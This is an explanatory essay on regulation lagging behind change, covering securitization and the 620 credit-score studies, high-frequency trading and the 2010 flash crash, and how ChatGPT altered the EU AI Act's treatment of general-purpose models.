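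The effect is hard to measure, because loans that lenders sell may differ from those they keep. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) addresses this by comparing loans to borrowers just above and just below a FICO score of 620. The score summarises a person's credit history, and the paper argues that investors were wary of loans to people who scored below 620. Someone with 621 is hardly a better risk than someone with 619, but the lender could sell the first loan more easily. If loans just above 620 turned out worse than those just below, the likely reason would be that they were easier to sell.

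Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little documentation, more than twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below. Those just above defaulted more often, though they should have been slightly safer. Their default rate within two years was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, when the average was 5 percent. For loans with full documentation, the cutoff was 600, and they found no significant difference in defaults between loans just above and just below it. This was consistent with their explanation, since full paperwork left less for a diligent lender to discover.

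Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that defaults jumped at a credit score of 620 but gave a different reason. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, had told lenders to examine applicants below 620 especially carefully. They also built the cutoff into the software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep. A lender would then check an applicant with a score of 619 more thoroughly than one with 621, even if it intended to sell neither loan. More bad risks would therefore be approved at 621, but securitization would not be the cause.

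The share of loans that lenders sold can distinguish the two explanations, because it should jump at 620 if ease of sale is the cause. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main data, which contained only securitized loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, and again at 660, but the share sold did not jump at either.

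Keys and colleagues replied that this mixed two separate markets, and that only private buyers, not Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had followed the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, which had only one market.

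The two sides also disagreed about what the effects of predatory lending laws in New Jersey and Georgia showed. Keys and colleagues reported that the differences at 620 shrank while the laws were at their strictest and returned soon afterwards, as they would if the laws had temporarily made loans harder to sell. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

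The missing jump in sales seriously weakens the 620 study, whose method depends on it, but doesn't prove that lenders stayed as careful when they sold their loans. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) returned to the question in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, using data on both sold and bank-held loans, and still found an effect in subprime loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman draw a more encouraging lesson from the cutoffs, that large buyers could use contracts, audits and software to partly control how lenders checked borrowers. Carelessness is therefore a plausible cause of some of the bad lending, but the 620 evidence isn't enough to show how much.

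### The repairs

American regulators closed the conduit exception in January 2010. New accounting standards were about to bring many securitized assets back onto bank balance sheets, and this time the regulators applied the capital charge to those assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule for Regulatory Capital Standards* (2010) announced the change. The regulators also reserved the power to treat a vehicle as part of a bank for capital purposes even if the accounting standards left it out. If a bank again uses a note worth 0.1% of a conduit's assets to move the conduit off its books, regulators can still require capital against it, provided they notice and are willing to act.

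In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act tried to discourage careless lending by requiring firms that securitize mortgages, or the lenders that made them, to keep 5% of the risk. This rule would have done nothing about conduits with liquidity guarantees, because their sponsors had already kept nearly all of the risk. The case for the rule is stronger for mortgages, but it assumes that lenders who sold their loans had stopped checking borrowers, which Bubb and Kaufman dispute.

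Congress also designed the risk retention requirement around a particular business model, in which a firm holds loans and then sells them. Some managers of corporate loan funds instead select loans on the open market for investors and never own them. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement did not apply to these managers, because they could not retain part of something they had never held.

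### How much was technology

Securitization did not arrive suddenly, although it is often described as an innovation that overtook its regulators. The securitized share of new American mortgage lending was 65.3% in 1993 and 67.6% in 2006. The subprime market changed faster. According to Keys and colleagues, the securitized share of subprime lending rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006, while yearly subprime lending grew from $65 billion to $500 billion. Credit scores and automated underwriting contributed from the mid-1990s by letting investors judge a loan from a few numbers, without knowing the borrower. This was a capability shift, but it took about ten years and regulators could watch it happen.

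Conduits needed hardly any new technology because they consisted of contracts, and the capital rules rewarded banks for writing those contracts in a particular way. Comparing Spain and Portugal with the rest of Europe comes close to an experiment on whether banks used conduits for regulatory arbitrage. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Elsewhere in Europe, most supervisors required little or no capital for conduit assets, even after new accounting standards had put conduits on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored many conduits.

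Differences among banks also suggest that they used conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. In a sample of 126 large banks, Acharya and colleagues found that those with less equity relative to total assets had more conduit paper with liquidity guarantees. They found no such link for credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but did not reduce required capital. If banks had wanted conduits mainly as investments, the type of guarantee should have mattered much less.

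Some demand would have existed without arbitrage. Firms other than commercial banks, most of them under lighter capital rules, sponsored about a quarter of the paper, and companies had ordinary reasons to raise cash against unpaid invoices. Two countries are also a small sample. Still, for commercial banks, the evidence favours arbitrage as a main cause of the growth and technology as a minor one.

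The rules also failed for different reasons over time. In 1988 the drafters could reasonably have overlooked how banks might use short-term guarantees once they had an incentive to do so. By 2004 regulators understood how conduits worked and had explained in writing why the guarantees carried credit risk, but they set a low capital charge because they thought the risk was small. Acting sooner or having better information would not have helped unless they had also judged the risk to be larger.

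Securitization is therefore good evidence about exemptions but weak evidence about sudden technical change. If one legal form requires $80 million of capital and another with almost the same risk requires none, business will move to the second form, which may grow far beyond the size at which the exemption seemed harmless.

Better wording was available from the start, since the 1988 accord imposed the full charge on asset sales "where the credit risk remains with the bank". Supervisors could have applied that test to liquidity guarantees by asking who would pay if the loans went bad, regardless of the contract's name or length. This would have required more judgement than checking whether a guarantee ran for more than a year, and banks would have argued over individual contracts. Spain and Portugal avoided both problems by charging the same amount whether a guarantee ran for more or less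 than a year.

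## Stock market rules and high-frequency trading, 2005 to 2026

Technology drove much more of the change in the stock market than it had in securitization, and the change came faster. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of the trading in its own listed shares, mostly through people on a trading floor. By October 2009 its share was 25.1%, and most trading was automated. These figures come from the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, asked the public whether its rules had kept pace with the market.

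### The specialist on the floor

Buyers and sellers of a share rarely turn up at the same moment. Someone who wants to sell at 10:00 may have to wait for a buyer who arrives at 10:05, unless a third person buys the shares and holds them for five minutes. On the NYSE floor, this was the job of the specialist, a trader responsible for a particular stock.

Specialists had to keep offering to buy and sell at reasonable prices, which softened sudden moves. The rules also restricted them from making trades that would push the price, such as buying up the shares on offer while the price was rising. In return, they had a privileged position on the floor, where orders for their stock arrived. The duty therefore fell on people who could see the trading, influence it and earn enough from it to make the duty worth accepting.

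The duty had limits, because a specialist could buy only as much stock as their firm could afford. After the crash of October 1987, a presidential task force found that some specialists had bought heavily as prices fell, while others had sold.

### Regulation NMS and the value of speed

In January 2005 the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill a small order that could trade immediately. Electronic markets were much faster, but an older rule protected the NYSE's trading floor from them. If the NYSE showed the best price, other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse one, even though a person at the NYSE had to respond to the order and the price might be gone by then. Nearly everyone who commented on the reform thought this protection was seriously outdated.

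The SEC removed it in 2005 with Regulation NMS (national market system). The core of the regulation, Rule 611 or the order protection rule, requires trading venues to have policies reasonably designed to prevent any trade at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, and only if a computer can reach that price immediately and automatically.

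Suppose exchange A offers 100 shares at $20.00 and exchange B offers 500 at $20.01. If a buyer sends B an order for 100 shares, B is not allowed to fill it at $20.01 while A's offer stands. It has to return the order or send it to A. A new exchange with few customers could therefore win business by showing a price one cent better than everyone else's. The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its prices in October 2006 because other markets could otherwise ignore them. By September 2009, no exchange handled more than 19.4% of trading in American shares.

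The rule joined these venues into something like one market, but their computers were in different buildings, and news of a price change took time to travel between them. If the price rises on one exchange, an offer on another is out of date until its owner withdraws it. A trader who learns of the rise first can buy at the old price. The official feed that combined prices from all the exchanges added a delay of up to about 10 milliseconds, so fast traders bought a separate feed from each exchange. To save millionths of a second, they also rented space for their own servers next to the exchanges' computers, which is called co-location.

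High-frequency traders are firms that use such tools to trade their own money many times a day, usually ending the day holding almost no stock. The SEC found no settled definition, but estimates typically put them at half or more of all share trading. Many did roughly what specialists had done, buying from one person and selling to another moments later, and exchanges paid them a small rebate for posting offers. Unlike specialists, they had no reserved place on a trading floor and no duty to keep trading. Most also had no customers who might have pressed them to continue on a bad day.

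The SEC had noticed all this before anything went wrong. In its January 2010 release, it asked whether the new firms supplied "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed". (Liquidity is the ease of buying or selling without moving the price.) The NYSE had replaced its specialists in 2008 with "designated market makers", who had lighter duties. But most trading in NYSE stocks now took place elsewhere, largely between firms that had never had such duties.

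### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about Greek government debt. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but this sale took 20 minutes.

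High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. Other firms bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders, who do not hold positions for long, sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, then traded largely with one another. In 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The company's program sold faster as volume rose, though few lasting buyers had appeared. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

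Before the low point, the program sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts sold by investors who were reducing their positions.

At 2:45:28 an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds to keep the price from falling further. New buyers arrived during the pause, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had shut off automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff had to decide whether the prices were real and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with shares they had meant to sell on. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number stopped trading altogether.

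Market makers had to quote prices for buying and selling at all times. A firm that had withdrawn from trading could meet this duty with a "stub quote", an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which nobody expected anyone to accept. But orders to sell at the best available price kept arriving, and in some stocks that price was now a stub quote of one cent. On a trading floor someone would probably have questioned a sale at one cent, but the computers completed it. Market makers who posted stub quotes had complied with the rule, but this did not help the sellers.

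Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled all 20,000-plus trades, but they did not cancel sales at 55% below the earlier price. Yet more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

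The NYSE had its own mechanism for interrupting automatic trading in a stock whose price moved too fast. In 2005 this would have slowed most of the trading in NYSE stocks. By 2010 traders could send orders to other venues, and Rule 611 let those venues ignore an NYSE price that was no longer automatic. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so a five-second pause there stopped everyone from trading it. One recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, but the contrast suggests that the spread of trading across many venues mattered as well as the speed of trading.

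### What the fast traders did

For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. From the three days before the crash, they identified accounts that bought and sold all day but held only small positions, and classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. More than 15,000 accounts traded in the period, but those 16 accounted for 34% of the volume before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash.

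The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The 16 accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both on the earlier days and during the crash, while the slower intermediaries' pattern changed during the crash. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. The planned sale was 75,000 contracts.

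Fast traders went on trading in the futures market in their usual way, which could not absorb a sale of that size. These results do not support the idea that they fled, though their selling coincided with further price falls. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with the economic theory that intermediaries choose to carry less risk than a rare, very large sale would require, because standing ready to trade all day is expensive.

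A duty to keep buying might have helped, but only if firms had held far more capital in reserve, a cost they would have recovered by offering worse prices on ordinary days. The E-mini had never had market makers with such duties, so the study cannot show how they would have performed. The market for American government bonds later showed a similar risk in relying on firms with no duty to trade. According to the Federal Reserve (2020), fast trading firms had helped keep the gap between buying and selling prices fairly small in earlier periods of stress, but in March 2020 the gap widened sharply even on the leading electronic platforms.

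### Whether speed helps investors

The spread is the gap between the best price at which someone can buy a share and the best price at which they can sell it. It is a cost to investors and income to intermediaries. As trading became automated, the average spread on small trades in NYSE stocks fell from 10.2 cents in 1993–2000 to 2.2 cents in 2001–2008, according to a study the SEC cites. But in 2001 exchanges also began pricing shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which made narrower spreads possible even without algorithms. The number of shares available at the best price also fell, from about 11,000 to 2,800.

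*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses a better test. In 2003 the NYSE began to publish its best prices automatically, where clerks had previously entered them by hand. The change made algorithmic trading easier, and the exchange introduced it for different stocks at different times, so the researchers could compare stocks with and without it. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies, but they found no clear effect for small ones. The market was fairly calm that year, so the result is weak evidence about a day like 6 May. It also covers all kinds of algorithms, including those that pension funds use to divide up large orders.

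*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examined what investors lose when traders race one another. It studied the E-mini and a fund that holds the same S&P 500 shares. Their prices should move together, so when one moves first, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed, and firms kept spending money to be slightly faster than each other. The paper proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then trade them all at one price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would gain nothing. The SEC had raised a similar possibility in 2010, with batches each second, but has not required it.

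Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted races between high-frequency traders in nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts, which ordinary trading records leave out. A large company's shares had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors roughly 0.005% of everything traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. If other stock markets resemble London, the total is about $5 billion a year worldwide.

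This is consistent with the evidence on spreads. Investors can be much better off than when clerks handled trades and still pay more than necessary because of the races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* estimates that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%, on a standard measure. The SEC also noted that share trading continued smoothly in the autumn of 2008, with volume at record levels. The case for returning to the trading floor is therefore weak. The flash crash exposed the narrower problem of what should happen when firms with no obligation to trade stop trading.

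### The repairs

Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in a single stock across all venues, but other fixes took years.

| Repair | In force | Time since the crash | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks (pilot) | June 2010 | 5 weeks | The price |
| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | 7 months | The market maker's quote and the market price |
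| Pre-trade risk controls | July 2011 | 14 months | The order and the broker's limits |
| Price bands | From April 2013 | 3 years | The price |
| Rules for exchanges' computer systems | November 2015 | 5½ years | Which firms run important systems |
| Audit trail | Brokers began reporting in June 2020 | 10 years | Who placed each order |

The pilot stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It acted only after a bad trade had happened, so one mistaken order could halt a stock. Price bands prevent such trades. During most of the day, venues may not trade the stock of most large companies at more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the market for a stock stays at the limit for 15 seconds, every venue pauses trading in it. WatersTechnology's trade-press article *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* concluded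 that without specialists the industry would have to get used to such interruptions.

Price bands also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 a steep fall at the opening set off 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, many of them funds that hold baskets of shares. The pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The bands prevented sales at a penny, but there were still too few buyers.

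Pre-trade controls are checks that a broker must run before an order reaches an exchange, such as whether the order is too large or more than the customer can afford. The SEC proposed them in January 2010, before the crash, because some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name. The controls would probably not have stopped the E-mini sale even if they had covered futures, since the seller intended the sale and could pay for it. They are better suited to stopping mistakes like Knight Capital's on 1 August 2012. The brokerage had installed new software incorrectly, and in 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It lost over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight the following year because it lacked controls that the rule already required, so the failure was in Knight's compliance and not due to an outdated rule.

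The rules for computer systems require exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative venues to test their technology and report breakdowns. They do not cover ordinary brokers or trading firms, whose software can also disrupt a market.

The audit trail was the slowest because it depends on identifying who placed each order. It is meant to let regulators follow every order in shares and listed options from the customer to the final trade, through every broker and exchange. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, and disputes over cost, control and privacy followed. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule as part of a plan to restructure the trail's governance and funding. The trail does not cover futures, where the flash crash began. American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large E-mini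 futures orders on the day of the crash without intending to fill them. He later pleaded guilty to misleading the market, but how much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

The pauses and bands, by contrast, worked without anyone knowing who was trading, or whether it was a person or a program. Some recent proposals would put similar automatic limits on AI agents for that reason. But these limits depend on a signal that a computer can read instantly and on venues that can all stop together. Stock market regulators had a price to measure and exchanges that they already supervised. The limits also depend on people being able to undo or tolerate the damage that happens before the stop.

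### The order protection rule in 2026

On 11 June 2026, the SEC's three sitting members voted unanimously to propose abolishing Rule 611 (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*). The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026.

The SEC's proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), argues that technology has made the rule unnecessary. In 2005 the links between exchanges were few and slow, but brokers' software can now search everywhere for the best price. The SEC also says that the rule has raised costs and encouraged too many exchanges to open, because other venues must take account of the best price on each new one. The 2005 rule was partly meant to encourage investors to display their orders publicly, but the share of orders trading against hidden ones has consistently risen.

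Some of the rule's critics never thought it was a good idea, so this may not be a simple case of obsolescence. SEC chair Paul Atkins dissented as a commissioner when the agency adopted the rule in 2005. His colleague Peirce (2026), in *Disorder Protection Rule*, calls the rules unnecessary, "if they ever were necessary". If the rule was a mistake from the start, faster computers only made it easier to correct.

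*SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate* (Schmerken, 2026) reports that many commenters agreed the rule had scattered trading over too many venues. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, objected to repeal. It estimated that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, according to *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news report on its letter. Citadel expects that brokers would bypass the best public prices more often, which would give traders less reason to post them. It suggests protecting only the prices of exchanges above a minimum volume, an alternative the SEC had also considered. This would address the small exchanges that depend on the rule while keeping the protection for most trading.

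In October an SEC official said that the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Investors would then rely on their broker's general duty of best execution, the duty to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available. This duty applies regardless of the number of exchanges or their speed, but it is harder for a customer to check than the rule. Anyone with the records can see that a trade took place at $20.01 while another exchange was offering $20.00, but whether the broker had a good reason for accepting the worse price is a matter of judgement.

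## How ChatGPT changed the draft EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The stock market changed after its rules were already in force. EU lawmakers were luckier with the AI Act, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while they were still negotiating it. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament then each settle their own version before they agree on a final text. This took a little over three years for the AI Act, so lawmakers still had time to change the draft after a new kind of AI product reached the public.

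### AI as a product with a purpose

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and modelled it on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer decides what a product is for, ensures it meets the requirements for that kind of product, and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. The *Explanatory Memorandum* published with the proposal likewise tied an AI system's risk class to its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

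Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk under the proposal because its intended purpose, recruitment, was on the list of high-risk uses. The provider was the company that developed the software and sold it under its own name. Before the first sale, the provider had to manage the risks, train the software on suitable data, document how it worked, build in automatic logs and make sure that people could oversee it. It then had to check its own compliance, add the CE mark and register the system in a public database. After the sale, it had to monitor the system and report serious incidents. The employer, which the draft called the "user" and the final Act calls the deployer, had to follow the instructions and watch for problems. An employer that gave the software a different purpose, or substantially modified it, would take over the provider's duties.

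The proposal banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required only a notice for others, including chatbots. The European Commission expected 85% of AI systems to face no requirements at all.

This design was reasonable because the same image recognition software can sort holiday photographs or help decide who may cross a border, and regulating both uses alike would make little sense. It also placed the duties on a party able to carry them out, since a company that sells a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for, chose the data and can fix the faults.

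The Commission had also tried to allow for change. It wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and it kept the list of AI techniques in an annex that it could update without a new law. It could also add high-risk uses within eight areas, including education, employment and policing. But it had no similar way to change the draft's assumption that each system reached the market with a purpose already set, which Reed would call an embedded business model.

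### A system without a purpose

A large language model can draft a poem, translate a contract or rank job applicants, and its developer does not have to pick one use. If the developer describes it as a tool for answering questions and writing text, its intended purpose is not on the high-risk list. The developer then has none of the high-risk duties, even if thousands of employers use the model to choose staff.

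Applying the high-risk procedure to such a model anyway would have been difficult. The proposal required training data to represent the people on whom the system was meant to be used, which for a general model could be anyone. Testing had to show that the system performed consistently with its intended purpose. Providers had to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems already classified as high-risk.

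Under the proposal, a firm that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have been the tool's provider, responsible for training data it had never seen. The proposal addressed this only in its preamble, which called for suppliers of software components, including "pre-trained models", to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that used them.

The drafters could have found this weakness in 2021. OpenAI had been selling access to its general-purpose model GPT-3 since 2020, and other firms were building products on it.

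### The Council's two repairs

The Council of the EU addressed general-purpose systems a year before ChatGPT's release, in a draft issued under Slovenia's rotating presidency. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (29 November 2021) declared that these systems had no intended purpose. Selling or using one would not, in itself, trigger any of the Act's requirements. Whoever put the system to a specific purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider.

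This followed from the Commission's design, but it left the duties with firms that often could not carry them out. A small company could test its recruitment tool for bias and perhaps reject a bad model, but it could not inspect or correct the model's training data. American railway workers were in a similar position when the law left them with the cost of accidents that only the companies could prevent.

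France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, moved towards regulating the developers. By 17 May member states were discussing a French text that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Ambassadors from the member states unanimously approved the Czech presidency's final text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release.

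The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have covered ChatGPT. It defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider meant to perform "generally applicable functions", and gave question answering as an example. Any such system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet the high-risk requirements. Where those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, the provider was to read this as the system's possible high-risk uses.

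The drafters had therefore kept the product safety method but applied it to many purposes instead of one. The developer of a general chatbot would have had to consider recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, asylum claims and every other use on the list. The Council recognised that the requirements would need adapting and left that to the Commission. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to specify how they applied, and member states would keep the final say.

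Providers could also avoid the obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. If authorities had read this loosely, a developer could have avoided nearly all the obligations with one sentence in its terms of service, but on a strict reading no popular chatbot could have qualified, because its developer would know that some customers ignore the instructions.

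### Parliament's rules for foundation models

With ChatGPT, the developer also offered a general-purpose model directly to anyone with a browser. Earlier models had mostly reached people through other companies' products, which fitted the Council's view of such a model as a component that someone else turns into a high-risk system. Now a person might ask ChatGPT whether to appeal against a refused welfare claim. No firm had built a benefits tool, and under the draft a private person was not a "user" with duties. The proposed chatbot notice would still have applied and worked as intended, but it did not address the quality of the advice.

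Parliament had not yet settled its position. The Council expected Parliament's committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but they did not agree on a text until 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The amendments created duties for providers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), from the law blog Inside Privacy, described this as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers would have to assess and mitigate risks and register their models in an EU database before release, according to the law firm Linklaters in *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption*. Content from generative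 systems such as ChatGPT would also have to be disclosed as AI-generated.

Parliament thus stopped tying duties to a model's purpose. The provider of any foundation model had duties, whether or not anyone used the model for something on the high-risk list, and whether the provider offered it as a service, inside a product or under an open licence. These duties still began when the model was released.

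It is hard to say how much of this was due to ChatGPT. The Council's drafts show that lawmakers already knew about the problem and had been moving towards regulating developers since the spring of 2022. ChatGPT probably led them to specify the rules in the Act itself, a task the Council had been willing to leave to the Commission.

### The December deal and the final chapter

Negotiators from the three institutions still had to combine the Council's rules for AI systems with Parliament's rules for AI models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

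The final Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and its answers come from a language model within it. The original rules about purposes and risk classes still apply to systems, while a new chapter covers general-purpose AI models.

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The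 Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Supervision changed as well. National authorities enforce the rules for most products in the EU, and under the Commission's proposal they would have supervised AI too. In a 2023 note, the presidency of the Council of the EU argued that rules for AI models would need more centralised oversight, through a new AI Office. The office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises the model providers. Central supervision suits an industry in which a few companies supply models to the whole continent.

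The chapter solved a problem in the 2021 draft. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool is still the tool's provider, but the model's developer must now give the firm information and has duties of its own that it cannot transfer by contract to companies that build on the model.

### What the new chapter assumed

The rules added for general-purpose models are based on a view of the AI industry in 2023, in which a developer trains a model and supplies it to downstream firms that build it into products. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to be built into a variety of downstream systems, and the duty to inform other firms is useful only if such firms exist. A developer that builds a chat product on its own model supplies the model to itself. The Act covers this case by treating a model as on the market once its developer offers a product that contains it, so one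 company can have the duties of both a model developer and a downstream firm.

Lawmakers also needed a way to identify dangerous models, since they could no longer rely on a model's purpose. They chose a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, a disputed measure but one that developers can calculate in advance. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model on other grounds, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it uses. This makes the measure easier to correct than the Act's other assumptions.

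Most of the duties also apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the definition excludes models used before then for research, development or prototyping. The main exception is that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. The question of how far the Act covers a model that its developer uses but never sells became urgent only in 2026.

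Lawmakers chose the market trigger deliberately. The European Commission had based the proposal chiefly on the EU's power to keep its internal market working, so rules about selling products had the firmest legal basis. The Council also protected research. Its 2021 draft exempted research that did not lead to a sale, and its 2022 draft exempted research and development on AI systems without that condition. Lawmakers accepted that the rules would not cover a dangerous model that never reached the market, though perhaps they did not expect unsold models to matter much.

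### How long it took

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

| Date | Event | Time from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 19 months before |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
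| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts foundation-model rules | 6 months |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 1 year |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model providers | 3 years 8 months |
| 2 August 2027 | Models sold before August 2025 must comply | 4 years 8 months |
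| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses | 5 years |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 5 years 8 months |

Of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the Commission's power to fine companies, lawmakers spent only about 12 agreeing on new rules. Most of the rest was time they deliberately allowed for companies to prepare and officials to work out the details, so a faster negotiation would have shortened the wait only slightly. Companies had legal duties during the final year of that period, though the Commission could not yet fine them.

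The last two dates come from an amendment that the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Under the original Act, the first group of high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026 and the second from a year later. So the model chapter, which lawmakers added late, has taken effect well before the product safety rules that the Commission proposed in 2021.

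### Two readings

On a favourable reading, the legislative process worked. Lawmakers identified a false assumption within seven months, tried several replacements and enacted one before the law applied to anyone. The parts of the proposal that did not depend on a system's purpose, such as the chatbot notice, needed much less revision. Reed had advised legislators to wait until business practice settles, and the EU's slow procedure unintentionally provided part of that delay.

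But this was partly luck, because if the institutions had finished in early 2022, the Act might have contained Slovenia's exemption, and they would have had to amend a law already in force. Such amendments are possible. The 2026 amendment postponing duties took only about seven months from the Commission's proposal to the Council's approval, although postponing duties is easier than agreeing on new ones.

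The less favourable reading is that lawmakers moved from writing rules around one business model to writing them around the next. They had learned that a model might have no fixed purpose, and they wrote rules for the general-purpose models of the time, which companies supplied to others and which mostly responded to prompts. *Regulating AI Agents* calls the Act's approach arguably appropriate for traditional and even generative AI, but agents were not yet widely used when lawmakers adopted the Act.

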